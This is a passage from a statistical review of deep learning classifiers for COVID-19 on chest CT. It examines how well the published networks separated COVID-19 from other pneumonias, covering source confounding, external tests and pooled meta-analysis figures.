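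Even 92.6 percent would be very good for this task. The interval around it, which allows for chance, is about 89 to 96 percent.

COVNet was less good at recognising CAP, labelling 152 of the 175 scans correctly. At most 13 of the 23 scans it missed can have been labelled COVID-19, so if each scan received one label, COVNet classed at least 10 CAP scans as showing no pneumonia. A doctor would worry about that error too, but the figures for COVID-19 do not show it.

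The scans date from August 2016 to February 2020. All the COVID-19 scans must come from the last few months of that period, so some comparison scans are up to three years older and source confounding is possible.

### How low the specificity could be

The same reasoning works for any study that reports its false positives and the makeup of its comparison group. If a test has F false positives and n patients with other pneumonia, then

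specificity against other pneumonia ≥ 1 − F/n

An AUC can be taken apart in a similar way. It is an average over pairs of patients, so the AUC for a mixed comparison group is an average of the AUCs for its parts, weighted by their size. If a share w of the group has other pneumonia,

AUC = w × AUC(other pneumonia) + (1 − w) × AUC(the rest)

The second AUC cannot exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest value that the AUC against other pneumonia could have:

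AUC(other pneumonia) ≥ (AUC − (1 − w)) / w

| Test | Other pneumonia, of all without COVID-19 | False positives | Specificity reported | Lowest possible against other pneumonia | Lowest possible AUC against other pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVNet | 175 of 307 | 13 | 96% | 93% | 0.93 |
| Jin and colleagues, main test | 730 of 1,964 | About 67 | 97% | 91% | 0.93 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Wuhan | 144 of 208 | 24 | 88% | 83% | 0.94 |
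| Zhang and colleagues, Guangzhou | 57 of 164 | 26 | 84% | 54% | 0.86 |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 60 of 136 | – | – | – | 0.77 |

These are lower limits, and the real values may be much higher. COVNet and Jin's system have strong results even in the worst case. The figures reported for Guangzhou don't show how well the system distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Zhang and colleagues' percentages for that city are consistent with 184 patients, 20 of them with COVID-19. The system found 18 of the 20 and raised 26 false alarms among the 164 others. If all the false alarms came from the 57 patients with other pneumonia, it correctly ruled out COVID-19 in only 31 of them (54%), little better than chance.

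When the system had to choose among COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, it made only 19 errors in Guangzhou. It therefore mislabeled at most 19 of the 57 other pneumonias as COVID-19, so its specificity against them was at least 67 percent.

A classifier can have a high AUC even when most of its positive results are wrong, as happened in Guangzhou. The AUC there was 0.95, but only 18 of the 44 positive results were correct, a positive predictive value of 41 percent. COVID-19 was uncommon among the patients scanned, and the cut-off produced too many false positives.

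The tests in Wuhan, Hefei and Guangzhou were prospective. The team set them up first and then followed patients as they came in, between late January and late March 2020, which protects against choosing convenient cases afterwards. But hospitals in these cities belonged to the consortium that supplied the training scans, so the clearest external result comes from outside China, where sensitivity was 87 percent and specificity 82 percent. That test seems to have included only 107 scans.

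### Jin's separate comparisons

Jin and colleagues avoided part of the problem by testing how well their system distinguished COVID-19 from one other disease at a time. They drew two small groups from the main test set, one with 50 community-acquired pneumonia (CAP) and 50 COVID-19 patients and the other with 20 influenza and 30 COVID-19 patients.

| Comparison | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients misclassified at a cut-off of 0.5 |
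|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or CAP | 0.97 | 96% | 92% | 8 of 100 |
| COVID-19 or influenza | 0.96 | 95% | 83% | 6 of 50 |

Influenza was harder to rule out than CAP, as expected, because the study's CAP cases were all non-viral. Five radiologists did worse than the classifier on the influenza comparison, averaging 76 percent accuracy. The published confidence interval for specificity against influenza, 78 to 88 percent, is too narrow to be right for 20 patients. A simple approximation gives about 67 to 100 percent.

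These comparisons were easier than diagnosis in a hospital, where nobody knows in advance that a patient has one of two particular diseases. The network's last step ignored the scores for diagnoses outside the group, so it could not mistake influenza for bacterial pneumonia. The radiologists also knew which two diseases to expect.

The main test was larger, with 3,199 scans from 2,688 patients, but easier in one respect, because nearly two thirds of the scans without COVID-19 were of people without pneumonia, mostly from two public collections of lung nodule scans. The COVID-19 scans date from February and March 2020, the CAP scans from 2019, and the influenza scans from 2016 to 2019, so diagnosis and date are as closely linked as in the Texas study.

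On the other hand, one of the three Wuhan hospitals was a temporary hospital for mild cases, so the COVID-19 group was not easy to classify. The team excluded the last scan of any patient with three or more scans, because it might show a lung that had already recovered.

On CC-CCII, the three-way diagnosis was 84 percent accurate, compared with 92 percent for the four-way diagnosis in the main test. Sensitivity for COVID-19 fell from 87 to 78 percent. The developers note that the dataset is missing Hounsfield values and defines the groups differently, which could account for some of the loss.

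They also ran the system on MosMedData, the Moscow dataset, which has no group with other pneumonias. The AUC was 0.93 and sensitivity rose to 94 percent, but specificity was only 66 percent, so the system flagged about a third of the 254 scans with no signs of viral pneumonia. A higher cut-off would have removed many false alarms, but a hospital would need its own scans with known diagnoses to find that cut-off.

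### Harmon and colleagues: 10 percent false positives

Harmon and colleagues tested their system on 326 patients with COVID-19 and 1,011 without it, and found an overall specificity of 93 percent. The system misclassified 10 percent of the 140 patients with a laboratory-confirmed pneumonia of another kind as having COVID-19, so its specificity against other pneumonias was 90 percent. The researchers also reported false positives by cause.

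| Cause of pneumonia | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial | 7 of 51 | 14% |
| Fungal | 3 of 18 | 17% |
| Viral | 3 of 61 | 5% |

Viral pneumonia caused the fewest errors, which is odd because radiologists find it the hardest to tell from COVID-19. The groups are small, so chance could explain the order.

A more worrying explanation is that the network may have learned to recognise where the scans came from. All 140 pneumonia patients were from one medical centre in Syracuse, New York, which had also supplied 356 training scans of patients without COVID-19. All the COVID-19 training scans came from China, Italy and Japan. A network that recognised Syracuse scans and called them negative would have very few false positives in this group, whatever the cause of the pneumonia. The training set contained only 28 other pneumonias, all from a different American centre, so the network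 had few examples of how they differ from COVID-19. The developers acknowledge that their positive and negative cases came from separate populations and that this limited their ability to judge how well the system generalises.

Sensitivity was easier to test on new hospitals. The team retrained the network without any patients from a Tokyo hospital, and the network then detected 87 of that hospital's 109 COVID-19 patients (80 percent). Another version, which averaged the scores of several lung regions, detected 74 (68 percent), though its validation accuracy had been similar. At a second hospital in Milan, which had supplied no training scans, the models detected only 53 to 60 percent of 15 patients. Ten of the 15 had advanced disease with consolidation in both lungs, and the training data may have contained too few such cases.

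### The 16-institution study: 64 percent of other pneumonias

Mortani Barbosa and colleagues built a three-dimensional network that receives two versions of each scan, one with the Hounsfield values inside the lungs and one that maps how likely each point is to be diseased. They tested it on 100 patients with COVID-19 and 100 without. Nearly equal numbers of the patients without COVID-19 had other pneumonias, interstitial lung disease (conditions that inflame or scar the tissue around the air sacs) or scans without disease.

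The network detected 90 of the 100 COVID-19 patients, with an overall specificity of 83 percent. It correctly ruled out COVID-19 in 94 percent of the scans without disease and 91 percent of those with interstitial lung disease, but in only 64 percent of those with other pneumonias.

The team also tried four other classifiers on the same 200 scans. Two used measurements such as the percentage of the lung that was diseased and how much of the disease lay near the surface. The third was COVNet, which the team retrained on its own data, and the fourth was the network that Harmon and colleagues had released, which the team ran without retraining. The table shows how many scans each classifier labeled as COVID-19.

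| Classifier | COVID-19 (100) | Interstitial lung disease (33) | Other pneumonia (33) | No disease (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's network | 90 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| COVNet, retrained | 86 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Harmon's network | 64 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| 32 measurements | 74 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 measurements | 86 | 21 | 19 | 0 |

Compared with the classifier based on 32 measurements, the team's network found 16 more COVID-19 patients, made eight fewer errors on interstitial lung disease, and made two more on other pneumonias. Deep learning therefore missed far fewer cases with roughly the same number of false alarms, but most of the gain in specificity came from fewer errors on interstitial lung disease, which is not an acute infection.

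In the study by Mortani Barbosa and colleagues, specificity would be 94 percent with only healthy people for comparison and 64 percent with only other pneumonias. This difference is evidence against their claim that the results by group demonstrate the method's robustness to different comparison groups. Suppose again that 40 percent of the pneumonia patients at a hospital have COVID-19. Someone who relied on the overall specificity of 83 percent would expect 78 percent of positive results to be correct, but at 64 percent specificity, only 62 percent would be.

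The 64 percent is inexact because it rests on only 33 patients, which gives an interval of about 47 to 80 percent. It also depends on the cut-off. The team chose the point on the curve closest to perfect sensitivity and specificity, with specificity calculated over the whole comparison group. Two thirds of that group were fairly easy to rule out, so a low cut-off reduced overall specificity only a little. A cut-off chosen for pneumonia patients alone might have given fewer false alarms but somewhat lower sensitivity. The team also picked the cut-off using the test scans, which makes the reported combination of sensitivity and specificity look a little better than it would on new patients.

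Patient selection also raised the sensitivity. The team excluded 64 COVID-19 patients whose scans showed no disease and 84 whose disease took up less than 1 percent of their lungs. These 148 patients made up 12 percent of the original COVID-19 group.

This network did much worse on other pneumonias than COVNet had in its original test. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the interval around COVNet's lowest possible specificity starts at 89 percent. Training data may partly explain the gap, because only 189 of this network's 2,063 training scans showed other pneumonias, whereas Li and colleagues had about 1,560 CAP scans outside their test set. The pneumonia group was also difficult, as it included aspiration pneumonia (from inhaled food or fluid) and organising pneumonia, an inflammatory reaction that can look very much like COVID-19.

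COVNet's original test may also have been too easy because of differences between hospitals and dates. The 16-institution study had such differences too, since 80 percent of its COVID-19 training scans were European and most of its other training scans were North American. But 31 of the 33 pneumonias in its test were North American, so a network that relied on geography would have tended to call them negative for COVID-19 and score better than 64 percent. This makes the low figure more credible as a measure of how hard the task is.

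### External centres and suspicious scans

IDANNet's developers used an even more demanding comparison group. They trained the model on 563 scans from five Chinese hospitals and tested it on 316 patients from two others, one in Shanghai and one in Wuhan. Every test patient had a scan on which ground glass was a main feature and which radiologists had reported as suspicious for COVID-19. RT-PCR then confirmed COVID-19 in 243 of them, so the comparison group was the 73 patients whom radiologists had wrongly suspected of having it.

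The AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.91 in the internal test. Sensitivity was 81 percent and specificity was 82 percent (60 of the 73). These figures are among the lowest in the first table, but they may be the most useful to a doctor because they come from patients whose diagnosis was in doubt. The Wuhan hospital supplied 233 of the patients. If most of them had COVID-19 and most of the comparison patients came from Shanghai, differences between the two hospitals may have helped the network distinguish the two groups.

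Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained their software on 667 patients in three groups: COVID-19, influenza or community-acquired pneumonia (CAP), and no infection. It first finds the abnormal areas in the lungs and then passes the relevant slices to a three-dimensional network, which takes 56 seconds per scan. For the 305 patients at the external centre, the AUC was 0.90 for COVID-19 and 0.92 for each of the other two groups.

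More than half of the comparison patients there had no infection. If the network separated these uninfected patients perfectly from those with COVID-19, its AUC against influenza and CAP was only 0.77 (see the table of limits). If its AUC against the uninfected patients was 0.95, its AUC against influenza and CAP was 0.84. The team scored its own paper against TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting prediction models, and found that it met 15 of 32 items.

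### The case for taking the results seriously

The samples were large for medical imaging. Jin's main test covered 2,688 patients and Harmon's covered 1,337, so chance can explain very little of the overall results. Several teams on different continents, using different network designs, found AUCs above 0.9. Easy comparison patients cannot fully explain these high AUCs either, because the limits calculated above show that COVNet and Jin's system must have had AUCs of at least 0.93 against other pneumonias alone in their own tests.

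Some of the results also held up at other hospitals. Jin's system had an AUC of 0.92 on CC-CCII, Vaidyanathan's had 0.90 at a new centre, and IDANNet had 0.87 on scans that looked like COVID-19. COVNet's design reached 0.90 when Mortani Barbosa and colleagues retrained it on Western patients. Later teams collected data even more widely, and *A deep learning based application for COVID 19 diagnosis on CT* drew on 20 institutions in seven European countries. All of this would be hard to explain if the networks had learned only the quirks of a few Chinese hospitals.

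Large samples do not remove source confounding, though, and the highest figures came from internal tests in which the date or hospital could reveal the diagnosis. The external results are lower but are stronger evidence. Together, they make it likely that CT networks in 2020 could distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias well above chance, with an accuracy closer to 80 percent than 95.

### Pooled results

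A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. For AI and COVID-19, the pooled figures look impressive.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020, X-ray and CT | 16 | 95% | – | – |
| 2022, CT | 32 | 87% | 85% | 0.94 |
| Jia et al., other pneumonias only | – | 92% | 91% | 0.96 |

The early figures are from *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Screening COVID-19 Patients Using Digital Images*, which covered papers up to 25 April 2020. The 2022 figures are from *Diagnostic performance of corona virus disease 2019 chest computer tomography image recognition*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues. Jia's results, cited in the review *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, are the most relevant because they concern distinguishing COVID-19 from other pneumonias.

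The 2022 meta-analysis combined studies that differed too much to pool well. Some compared COVID-19 patients with healthy people, some with bacterial pneumonia patients, and some with a mixture. I², which estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance, was 99.5 percent. The confidence interval for the pooled sensitivity was narrow, at 85 to 89 percent, but it describes the average of the studies, so a hospital's own result could easily fall far outside it. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for good results to be published more often than bad ones.

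The meta-analysis also appears to have counted nearly the same images four times. Its table of included studies gives 349 COVID-19 cases and 397 others for three studies, and 347 and 397 for a fourth. COVID-CT contains 349 COVID-19 images and 397 others. One of the four studies is Pham's, whose random split had inflated its accuracy.

Wang, Ma and colleagues report a total of 51,392 confirmed patients, but the patient numbers in their table add up to only about 7,900. The total is probably so much larger because they counted a study once for each network it tested on the same scans. Even 7,900 is too high, because the patient column includes people with other pneumonias for some studies. For Jin's study, the table lists such patients under "normal people" instead.

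A meta-analysis also can't correct flaws in the studies it pools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19*, used PROBAST to assess 60 papers on diagnosis or prognosis and rated every one at high risk of bias. They did not pool the results, which was sensible given how widely they varied. Among the CT studies that compared COVID-19 with other pneumonias, one network had an AUC of 0.73, with a sensitivity of 73 percent and a specificity of 62 percent. Another, whose test set also included scans without pneumonia, had an AUC of 1.00.

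Their table also shows that accuracy can be high even when specificity is low. A system by Ni and colleagues had an accuracy of 94 percent, a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 25 percent. These figures are consistent only if about 92 percent of the patients had COVID-19, in which case a program that called everyone positive would have been 92 percent accurate.

### Models for several causes of pneumonia

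Reviewers are still studying COVID-19 detectors. For *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia on Chest Imaging*, Chapman, Willner and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to October 2025. But COVID-19 is only one of many possible causes of pneumonia, and a doctor treating pneumonia today wants to know the cause. Some developers have therefore turned to networks that choose among several causes.

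The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (2026) lists several such models. A 2023 model by Xie and colleagues separates COVID-19 from other viral, bacterial and mycoplasma pneumonia. Another 2023 model, by Wang and colleagues, sorts scans into bacterial, fungal and viral pneumonia, without a separate class for COVID-19. It used data from 2,763 patients at four hospitals and had an AUC of 0.96 on its training scans, 0.82 on the test set and 0.88 on an external dataset. The AUC of a network by Ouyang and colleagues (2020), which only had to separate COVID-19 from community-acquired pneumonia, fell much less between training and testing, from 0.99 to 0.95. The review notes that neither paper reported calibration, meaning whether a score of 0.8, for example, is right about 80 percent of the time.

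*An Artificial Intelligence Model Outperformed Experienced Clinicians* (Jin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) comes from a different team than the 2020 system and describes a network that chooses among ten diagnoses. The data came from 1,091 patients with a definite diagnosis and were collected at one Shanghai hospital between 2015 and 2022. The ten classes include bacterial and atypical pneumonia, tuberculosis, three fungal infections, lung cancer and other conditions that mimic pneumonia. None of the classes is COVID-19, so the network would have to give a COVID-19 patient some other diagnosis.

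The better of the two models, which used other information as well as the scan, had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.64 for experienced radiologists and lung specialists given the same information. The model ranked ten possible diagnoses. The top-ranked diagnosis was correct in 53 percent of patients, and the correct diagnosis was among the top three in 82 percent. A doctor could not choose a treatment based on the top diagnosis alone, but the top three could help in deciding which laboratory tests to order first. The AUC was 0.78 on 59 patients from an external dataset, an average of about six per diagnosis.

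## Tests on scans from other hospitals

A classifier's accuracy can fall at a new hospital for several reasons that need different remedies. More of the patients without COVID-19 may have another pneumonia, which makes the comparison harder. The scans may also differ from the training scans in equipment, settings, patients or disease, which researchers call domain shift. This can make the network rank patients incorrectly. It can also raise or lower all the scores together, so that the ranking stays correct but the old cut-off is no longer suitable.

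### Ranking errors and cut-off errors

The AUC measures ranking and ignores the cut-off, so comparing it with accuracy helps to separate the two problems. If half the patients have COVID-19, and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy that any cut-off can give is

best accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUC of 0.80 allows at most 72 percent accuracy. An AUC of 0.90 allows up to 82 percent, but a cut-off set one standard deviation too high reduces this to 72 percent, with a sensitivity of 46 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. Moving the cut-off is enough to correct the second problem, but a hospital with the lower AUC needs a better network.

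In *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*, Harmon and colleagues retrained their classifier without Tokyo patients, and the version that averages several lung regions then detected only 68 percent of the Tokyo patients with COVID-19. The cut-off seems to be the main problem, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, hardly changed over the whole test set (0.938 instead of 0.947). Tokyo supplied 109 of the 386 COVID-19 patients in that test, so if the AUC for the others stayed the same, the AUC for the Tokyo patients was still about 0.92. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.376, a value the team chose using the test results, raised overall sensitivity from 75 to about 84 percent and reduced specificity only from 95 to 93 percent.

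The false-alarm rate also depended on why doctors had ordered the scan. Harmon and colleagues report false positives in 4 to 6 percent of cancer patients. Among patients scanned for other reasons, the rate ranged from 3 percent for general evaluation to 27 percent for acute or trauma care. The same network could therefore have very different specificity at two hospitals with identical scanners if they scan patients for different reasons.

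### Networks from Texas, China and Iran

Nguyen and colleagues found the largest drops in performance. They trained nine networks of the same design, three on a single dataset and six on combinations of datasets, and tested each on held-out patients from every dataset.

| Dataset | COVID-19 patients | Comparison patients | AUC of the network trained on it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 101 | 118 with signs of infection, 118 without | 0.83 |
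| China (CC-CCII) | 929 | 964 with other pneumonia, 849 with normal lungs | 0.99 |
| Iran (COVID-CTset) | 95 | 282 with normal lungs | 0.87 |
| Moscow (MosMedData) | 856 | None | – |

The three networks trained on a single dataset had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.57 on datasets not used to train them. Training on several datasets improved performance on those same datasets. Adding the Iranian scans to the training data, for example, raised the AUC on the Texas scans from 0.83 to 0.94. But on datasets left out of training, the networks trained on several datasets had AUCs of only 0.38 to 0.54.

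The comparison groups differ so much that one might blame them for the collapse. The Iranian network never saw another pneumonia in training, so it had no reason to learn how COVID-19 differs from one. Suppose it had learned only to tell abnormal lungs from normal ones. On CC-CCII it would then rank COVID-19 patients above everyone with normal lungs, who make up 47 percent of the comparison group, and would be guessing about the rest:

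AUC = 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.73

No network trained on a single dataset came close to that figure on scans from other datasets. The reverse test, with a network trained on scans from China and tested on scans from Iran, should have been even easier, because the network only had to detect abnormal lungs to do well. The networks must have failed at something more basic than telling two pneumonias apart.

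One possible cause of the weaker results on outside scans is the brightness scale. The team seems to have rescaled each scan by its own lowest and highest values instead of using a fixed range of Hounsfield units. A patch of ground glass at −600 HU then gets a brightness of 0.10 in a scan that runs from −1,000 to 3,000 HU, but 0.29 if the archive had already cut the range to −1,000 to 400 HU. Healthy lung at −850 HU gets 0.11 in the cut scan, so healthy lung in one dataset can be as bright as ground glass in another. The team varied the scaling during training to make the networks less sensitive to such differences, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

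Nguyen and colleagues suspect that having only 256 grey levels in some CC-CCII images also contributed. The coarseness alone probably mattered little, because 256 levels spread over 1,400 HU are about 5 HU apart, while ground glass differs from healthy lung by a couple of hundred HU. The loss of the Hounsfield scale is the more serious problem.

The networks also received whole slices, with no step to isolate the lungs, so they could base a classification on anything in the image. In Texas, doctors often ordered the COVID-19 scans to look for blood clots in the lungs, which requires a contrast dye that brightens the vessels. If fewer of the 2019 comparison patients had the dye, a network could have learned to associate it with COVID-19.

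Slice thickness could also have shifted the scores. The network took 128 slices at a time, and for longer scans it moved along in steps of 32 slices and kept the highest COVID-19 score. A scan of 300 slices therefore has about six chances to produce a false alarm, compared with one for a scan of 60 slices. Because thinner slices mean more slices per scan, a cut-off chosen on thick slices would be too low for thin ones.

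The figures from Texas are imprecise, since its test set contained only 20 patients with COVID-19 and 48 without. For a network that guesses, the standard error of the AUC is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

which is 0.08 for groups of that size. Chance alone could produce anything from about 0.35 to 0.65, so an AUC of 0.41 there would not show that a network was worse than guessing. The standard deviations in the paper are much smaller, but they come from repeating the prediction with parts of the network switched off and do not measure the luck of which patients were in the test. CC-CCII supplied 549 test patients, so chance is a poor explanation for low AUCs there.

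The cut-offs for a positive result also failed at other hospitals. The Iranian network classified only 38 percent of Texas patients correctly, while calling every patient negative would have been correct for 71 percent. But the network's AUC was near 0.5, so no other cut-off would have made it useful.

All 856 patients the team used from the Moscow data had COVID-19. Adding them to the training data lowered performance on the other datasets, probably because a network could classify them all correctly by recognising scans from Moscow.

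### Three networks on pneumonia patients only

Jaiswal and colleagues included only patients with visible lung infiltrates, which excluded those who are easy to distinguish from COVID-19 cases. The COVID-19 patients all had a positive RT-PCR in the 48 hours before the scan. On the 600 test scans, COVNet had an accuracy of 77 percent, a sensitivity of 68 percent, a specificity of 86 percent and an AUC of 0.86. DeCoVnet had 75 percent accuracy, 61 percent sensitivity, 90 percent specificity and an AUC of 0.86. AD3D-MIL had 74 percent accuracy, 58 percent sensitivity, 91 percent specificity and an AUC of 0.84.

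Much of the fall from the original figures appeared before the networks were tested on scans from new hospitals, so failure to generalise explains only part of it. On validation scans from the same Chinese centres as the training scans, average accuracy was already only 81 percent for COVNet, 82 percent for DeCoVnet and 84 percent for AD3D-MIL. If anything, these figures are too high, as validation scores tend to be.

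The first reports gave accuracies of 90 percent for DeCoVnet and 98 percent for AD3D-MIL. Both models were less accurate after retraining on 991 scans. A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the drop, because DeCoVnet's developers had worked with only 630 scans and AD3D-MIL's with 460. The harder comparison is a better explanation. The reason is less clear for COVNet, because its developers had more than four times as many scans as Jaiswal's team.

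The table compares each network's accuracy with the highest accuracy its AUC would allow under the bell-curve formula. The formula requires equal numbers of patients with and without COVID-19, and the Chinese and German halves of the test each had 150 of each.

| Network and test | AUC | Accuracy | Best accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVNet, China | 0.87 | 77.5% | 79% |
| COVNet, Germany | 0.84 | 75.7% | 76% |
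| DeCoVnet, China | 0.88 | 76.4% | 80% |
| DeCoVnet, Germany | 0.84 | 73.9% | 76% |
| AD3D-MIL, China | 0.88 | 79.6% | 80% |
| AD3D-MIL, Germany | 0.81 | 68.2% | 73% |

COVNet lost less than two percentage points between China and Germany, and DeCoVnet lost two and a half. With 300 patients in each half, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. AD3D-MIL lost 11 points, which is less likely to be chance. By the formula, a little over half of that loss came from poorer ranking and the rest from the cut-off. This split is rough because real scores don't follow perfect bell curves and the final answer came from a vote among five versions of the network.

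The German half was in some ways a fairer test than the Chinese data. Each of the three German hospitals supplied 50 patients with COVID-19 and 50 with other pneumonias, so recognising the hospital would not have helped a network. The two groups were also of similar age. In the full Chinese collection, Jilin supplied 69 COVID-19 scans and 299 others, while Wuhan supplied 446 and 292, so someone who knew only the hospital could classify 65 percent of the scans correctly. In addition, 54 percent of the German scans were low-dose and therefore noisier, whereas all the Chinese ones were full-dose. COVNet's 76 percent in Germany is thus good evidence that it had learned something about the disease, although many of the comparison scans still dated from before the pandemic.

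The retrained networks nearly matched the pooled specificity in Jia's meta-analysis but missed a third or more of the COVID-19 cases.

The mix of disease stages may have contributed. Early cases made up 53 of the 462 COVID-19 scans in training (11 percent) but 101 of the 300 in the test (34 percent). If a network detects early disease less often than later disease, the change in the mix lowers its sensitivity by

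(0.34 − 0.11) × (sensitivity in later stages − sensitivity in early disease)

A gap of 30 percentage points would lower overall sensitivity by about 7 points and, because half the test patients had COVID-19, accuracy by 3 or 4 points. That is about the size of the drop from validation to the Chinese half of the test. The networks may also have been worse at recognising early cases because they were trained on few of them, which would widen the gap. But Jaiswal and colleagues don't report sensitivity by stage, so the effect is unknown.

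The stage mix doesn't affect specificity, and it can't explain why validation accuracy was already 81 to 84 percent, because the validation scans came from the same collection as the training scans, which had few early cases. The networks also missed some later disease. All three failed to recognise one patient in the absorption stage, who had consolidation and thickened septa in both lungs.

Jaiswal's team also collected results from four other groups that had tested COVNet and DeCoVnet on their own data. Three of them reported accuracy, which for COVNet was 68, 69 and 94 percent. The 94 percent came from a comparison with healthy people, and the two lower figures from choosing among several diagnoses, including H1N1 influenza. In all four papers the group's own new network did best, perhaps partly because developers tune their own design more carefully than a rival's.

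### A test at six European institutions

The network in *A deep learning based application for COVID 19 diagnosis on CT* did better on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Its developers, the Imaging COVID-19 AI initiative, split 20 European institutions into 11 for training, three for validation and six for testing. The network classified each scan as COVID-19, another lung infection or no signs of infection. Its sensitivity for COVID-19 against the other two classes was 87 percent, and its specificity was 94 percent. The COVID-19 and comparison scans were all taken between December 2019 and July 2020, so, unlike in Texas, a scan's date could not reveal its diagnosis.

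The weakness is again the comparison group. Of the 474 test patients, 278 had COVID-19, 133 had no signs of infection and only 63 had another infection. A specificity of 94 percent among the 196 patients without COVID-19 means about 12 false positives. If all 12 had another infection, specificity against other infections was 81 percent, with an interval of roughly 71 to 91 percent. Even this worst case is well above the 64 percent that Mortani Barbosa and colleagues found for their network in the 16-institution study.

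The way the team chose and labelled patients may have improved the classifier's results. The team labelled patients using both laboratory results and imaging findings, and excluded those who did not meet the criteria for any of the three groups. About 8 percent of the collected scans were removed before the team built the classifier, and some of them may have been hard to diagnose. Some patients in the other-infection group had no proven respiratory pathogen. The reported positive predictive value of 95 percent also depends on the share of test patients who had COVID-19, which was 59 percent. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 62 percent if only 10 percent of patients had COVID-19.

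The paper also gives an AUC of 0.83 for COVID-19 against other cases, which sits oddly with the other two figures. A curve that passes through 87 percent sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 6 percent has an area of at least

0.87 × 0.94 = 0.82

but it comes that close to the minimum only if the network finds almost no COVID-19 cases at stricter cut-offs and almost no additional ones at looser cut-offs. Straight lines from the corners of the graph to that one point already enclose an area of 0.905. The developers also report no false positives among scans with a COVID-19 score of 0.75 or more, so the curve must rise before it reaches a false-alarm rate of 6 percent.

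The program's two-step decision rule does not explain the mismatch unless many scans had scores in a narrow range. If the score for "no signs of infection" was above 0.45, the program gave that answer. Otherwise it answered COVID-19 if the COVID-19 score was above 0.45, and "other infection" if it was not. Because the three scores add up to 1, the first step can overrule a COVID-19 score above 0.45 only when that score and the "no signs of infection" score are both between 0.45 and 0.55. For all other scans, the rule identifies COVID-19 just as a single cut-off of 0.45 on the COVID-19 score would.

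The AUC of 0.83 for COVID-19 seems more likely to be a misprint or a mix-up between classes. The average over the three classes was 0.91, so the other two would have to average 0.95, although "other infection" is usually the hardest class. The 0.83 would make more sense as the AUC for that class. It also equals the negative predictive value in the same table.

The rule classifies a scan with scores of 0.40 for COVID-19, 0.35 for no infection and 0.25 for another infection as "other infection", even though that is the least likely of the three. It puts doubtful scans in that class by default, which protects the specificity for COVID-19 but makes an "other infection" result less trustworthy.

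### Why the three results differ

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Jaiswal and colleagues | Imaging COVID-19 AI initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from training to external test | Between countries | China to Germany | Between European institutions |
| Brightness scale | Apparently each scan's own range | Fixed range for each network | Fixed range |
| Lungs isolated | No | Yes | Yes |
| External patients without COVID-19 | Varied by dataset | All had pneumonia | 63 of 196 had another infection |
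| External result | AUC 0.41–0.57 | AUC 0.81–0.84 | 87% sensitivity, 94% specificity |

COVNet's AUC fell only from 0.87 on Chinese scans to 0.84 on German ones, so a change of country does not by itself reduce a network's accuracy to chance. Image preparation is the most plausible reason Nguyen's networks did so much worse. Their slices were unmasked and varied in brightness, whereas the other two teams masked the lungs and standardized brightness beforehand. The evidence is indirect, because the studies also used different patients and designs. Retraining Nguyen's networks on masked lungs with a fixed Hounsfield range would test this explanation properly, at least for the datasets that still have Hounsfield values.

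The gap between the European initiative's results and those of Jaiswal's team probably has more to do with differences in the patients than in the images. Two thirds of the initiative's patients without COVID-19 had no signs of infection. The initiative also trained on scans from more institutions, in the same part of the world as the test, which may have helped.

### Other external tests

Developers of medical AI knew about the problem before the pandemic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), a network for chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.93 on images from the two American hospital systems that supplied its training data and 0.82 on images from a third. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave an AUC of 0.86 on the first two, so the network could have achieved much of its score by identifying the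 hospital system instead of signs of pneumonia.

Those losses are larger than usual in published work. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compared internal and external results for 77 studies and found an average drop of 6 percent. Performance fell by 10 percent or less in 78 percent of the studies and by 44 percent in the worst one. The average drop across the field is probably larger, because most of the studies in the review had no external test and teams have less reason to publish poor external results.

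COVID-19 classifiers have shown both small and large drops in performance on outside data. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a test by Silva and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 88 to 56 percent when the network was tested on another dataset. It also describes an earlier study in which AUCs fell by 3 to 10 percent while specificity fell by as much as 34 percent. AUC alone misses most of that decline because it measures how well a model ranks scans, which largely held up, and not whether the model's cut-off still works well on new data.

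A large drop in specificity is not always caused by a badly placed cut-off. In *A deep learning algorithm using CT images to screen for Corona virus*, specificity fell from 87 to 67 percent in the external test while sensitivity stayed above 80 percent, but the AUC also fell, from 0.93 to 0.81. By the formula, an AUC of 0.81 allows an average of sensitivity and specificity of about 73 percent. The network's average was already 75, so a higher cut-off would only have exchanged false alarms for missed cases. Using several images from each patient helped more, giving a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 86 percent.

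The paper's reported external accuracy of 79 percent for single images appears to be wrong. Its predictive values imply that about a third of the patients had COVID-19, which would make the accuracy about 72 percent.

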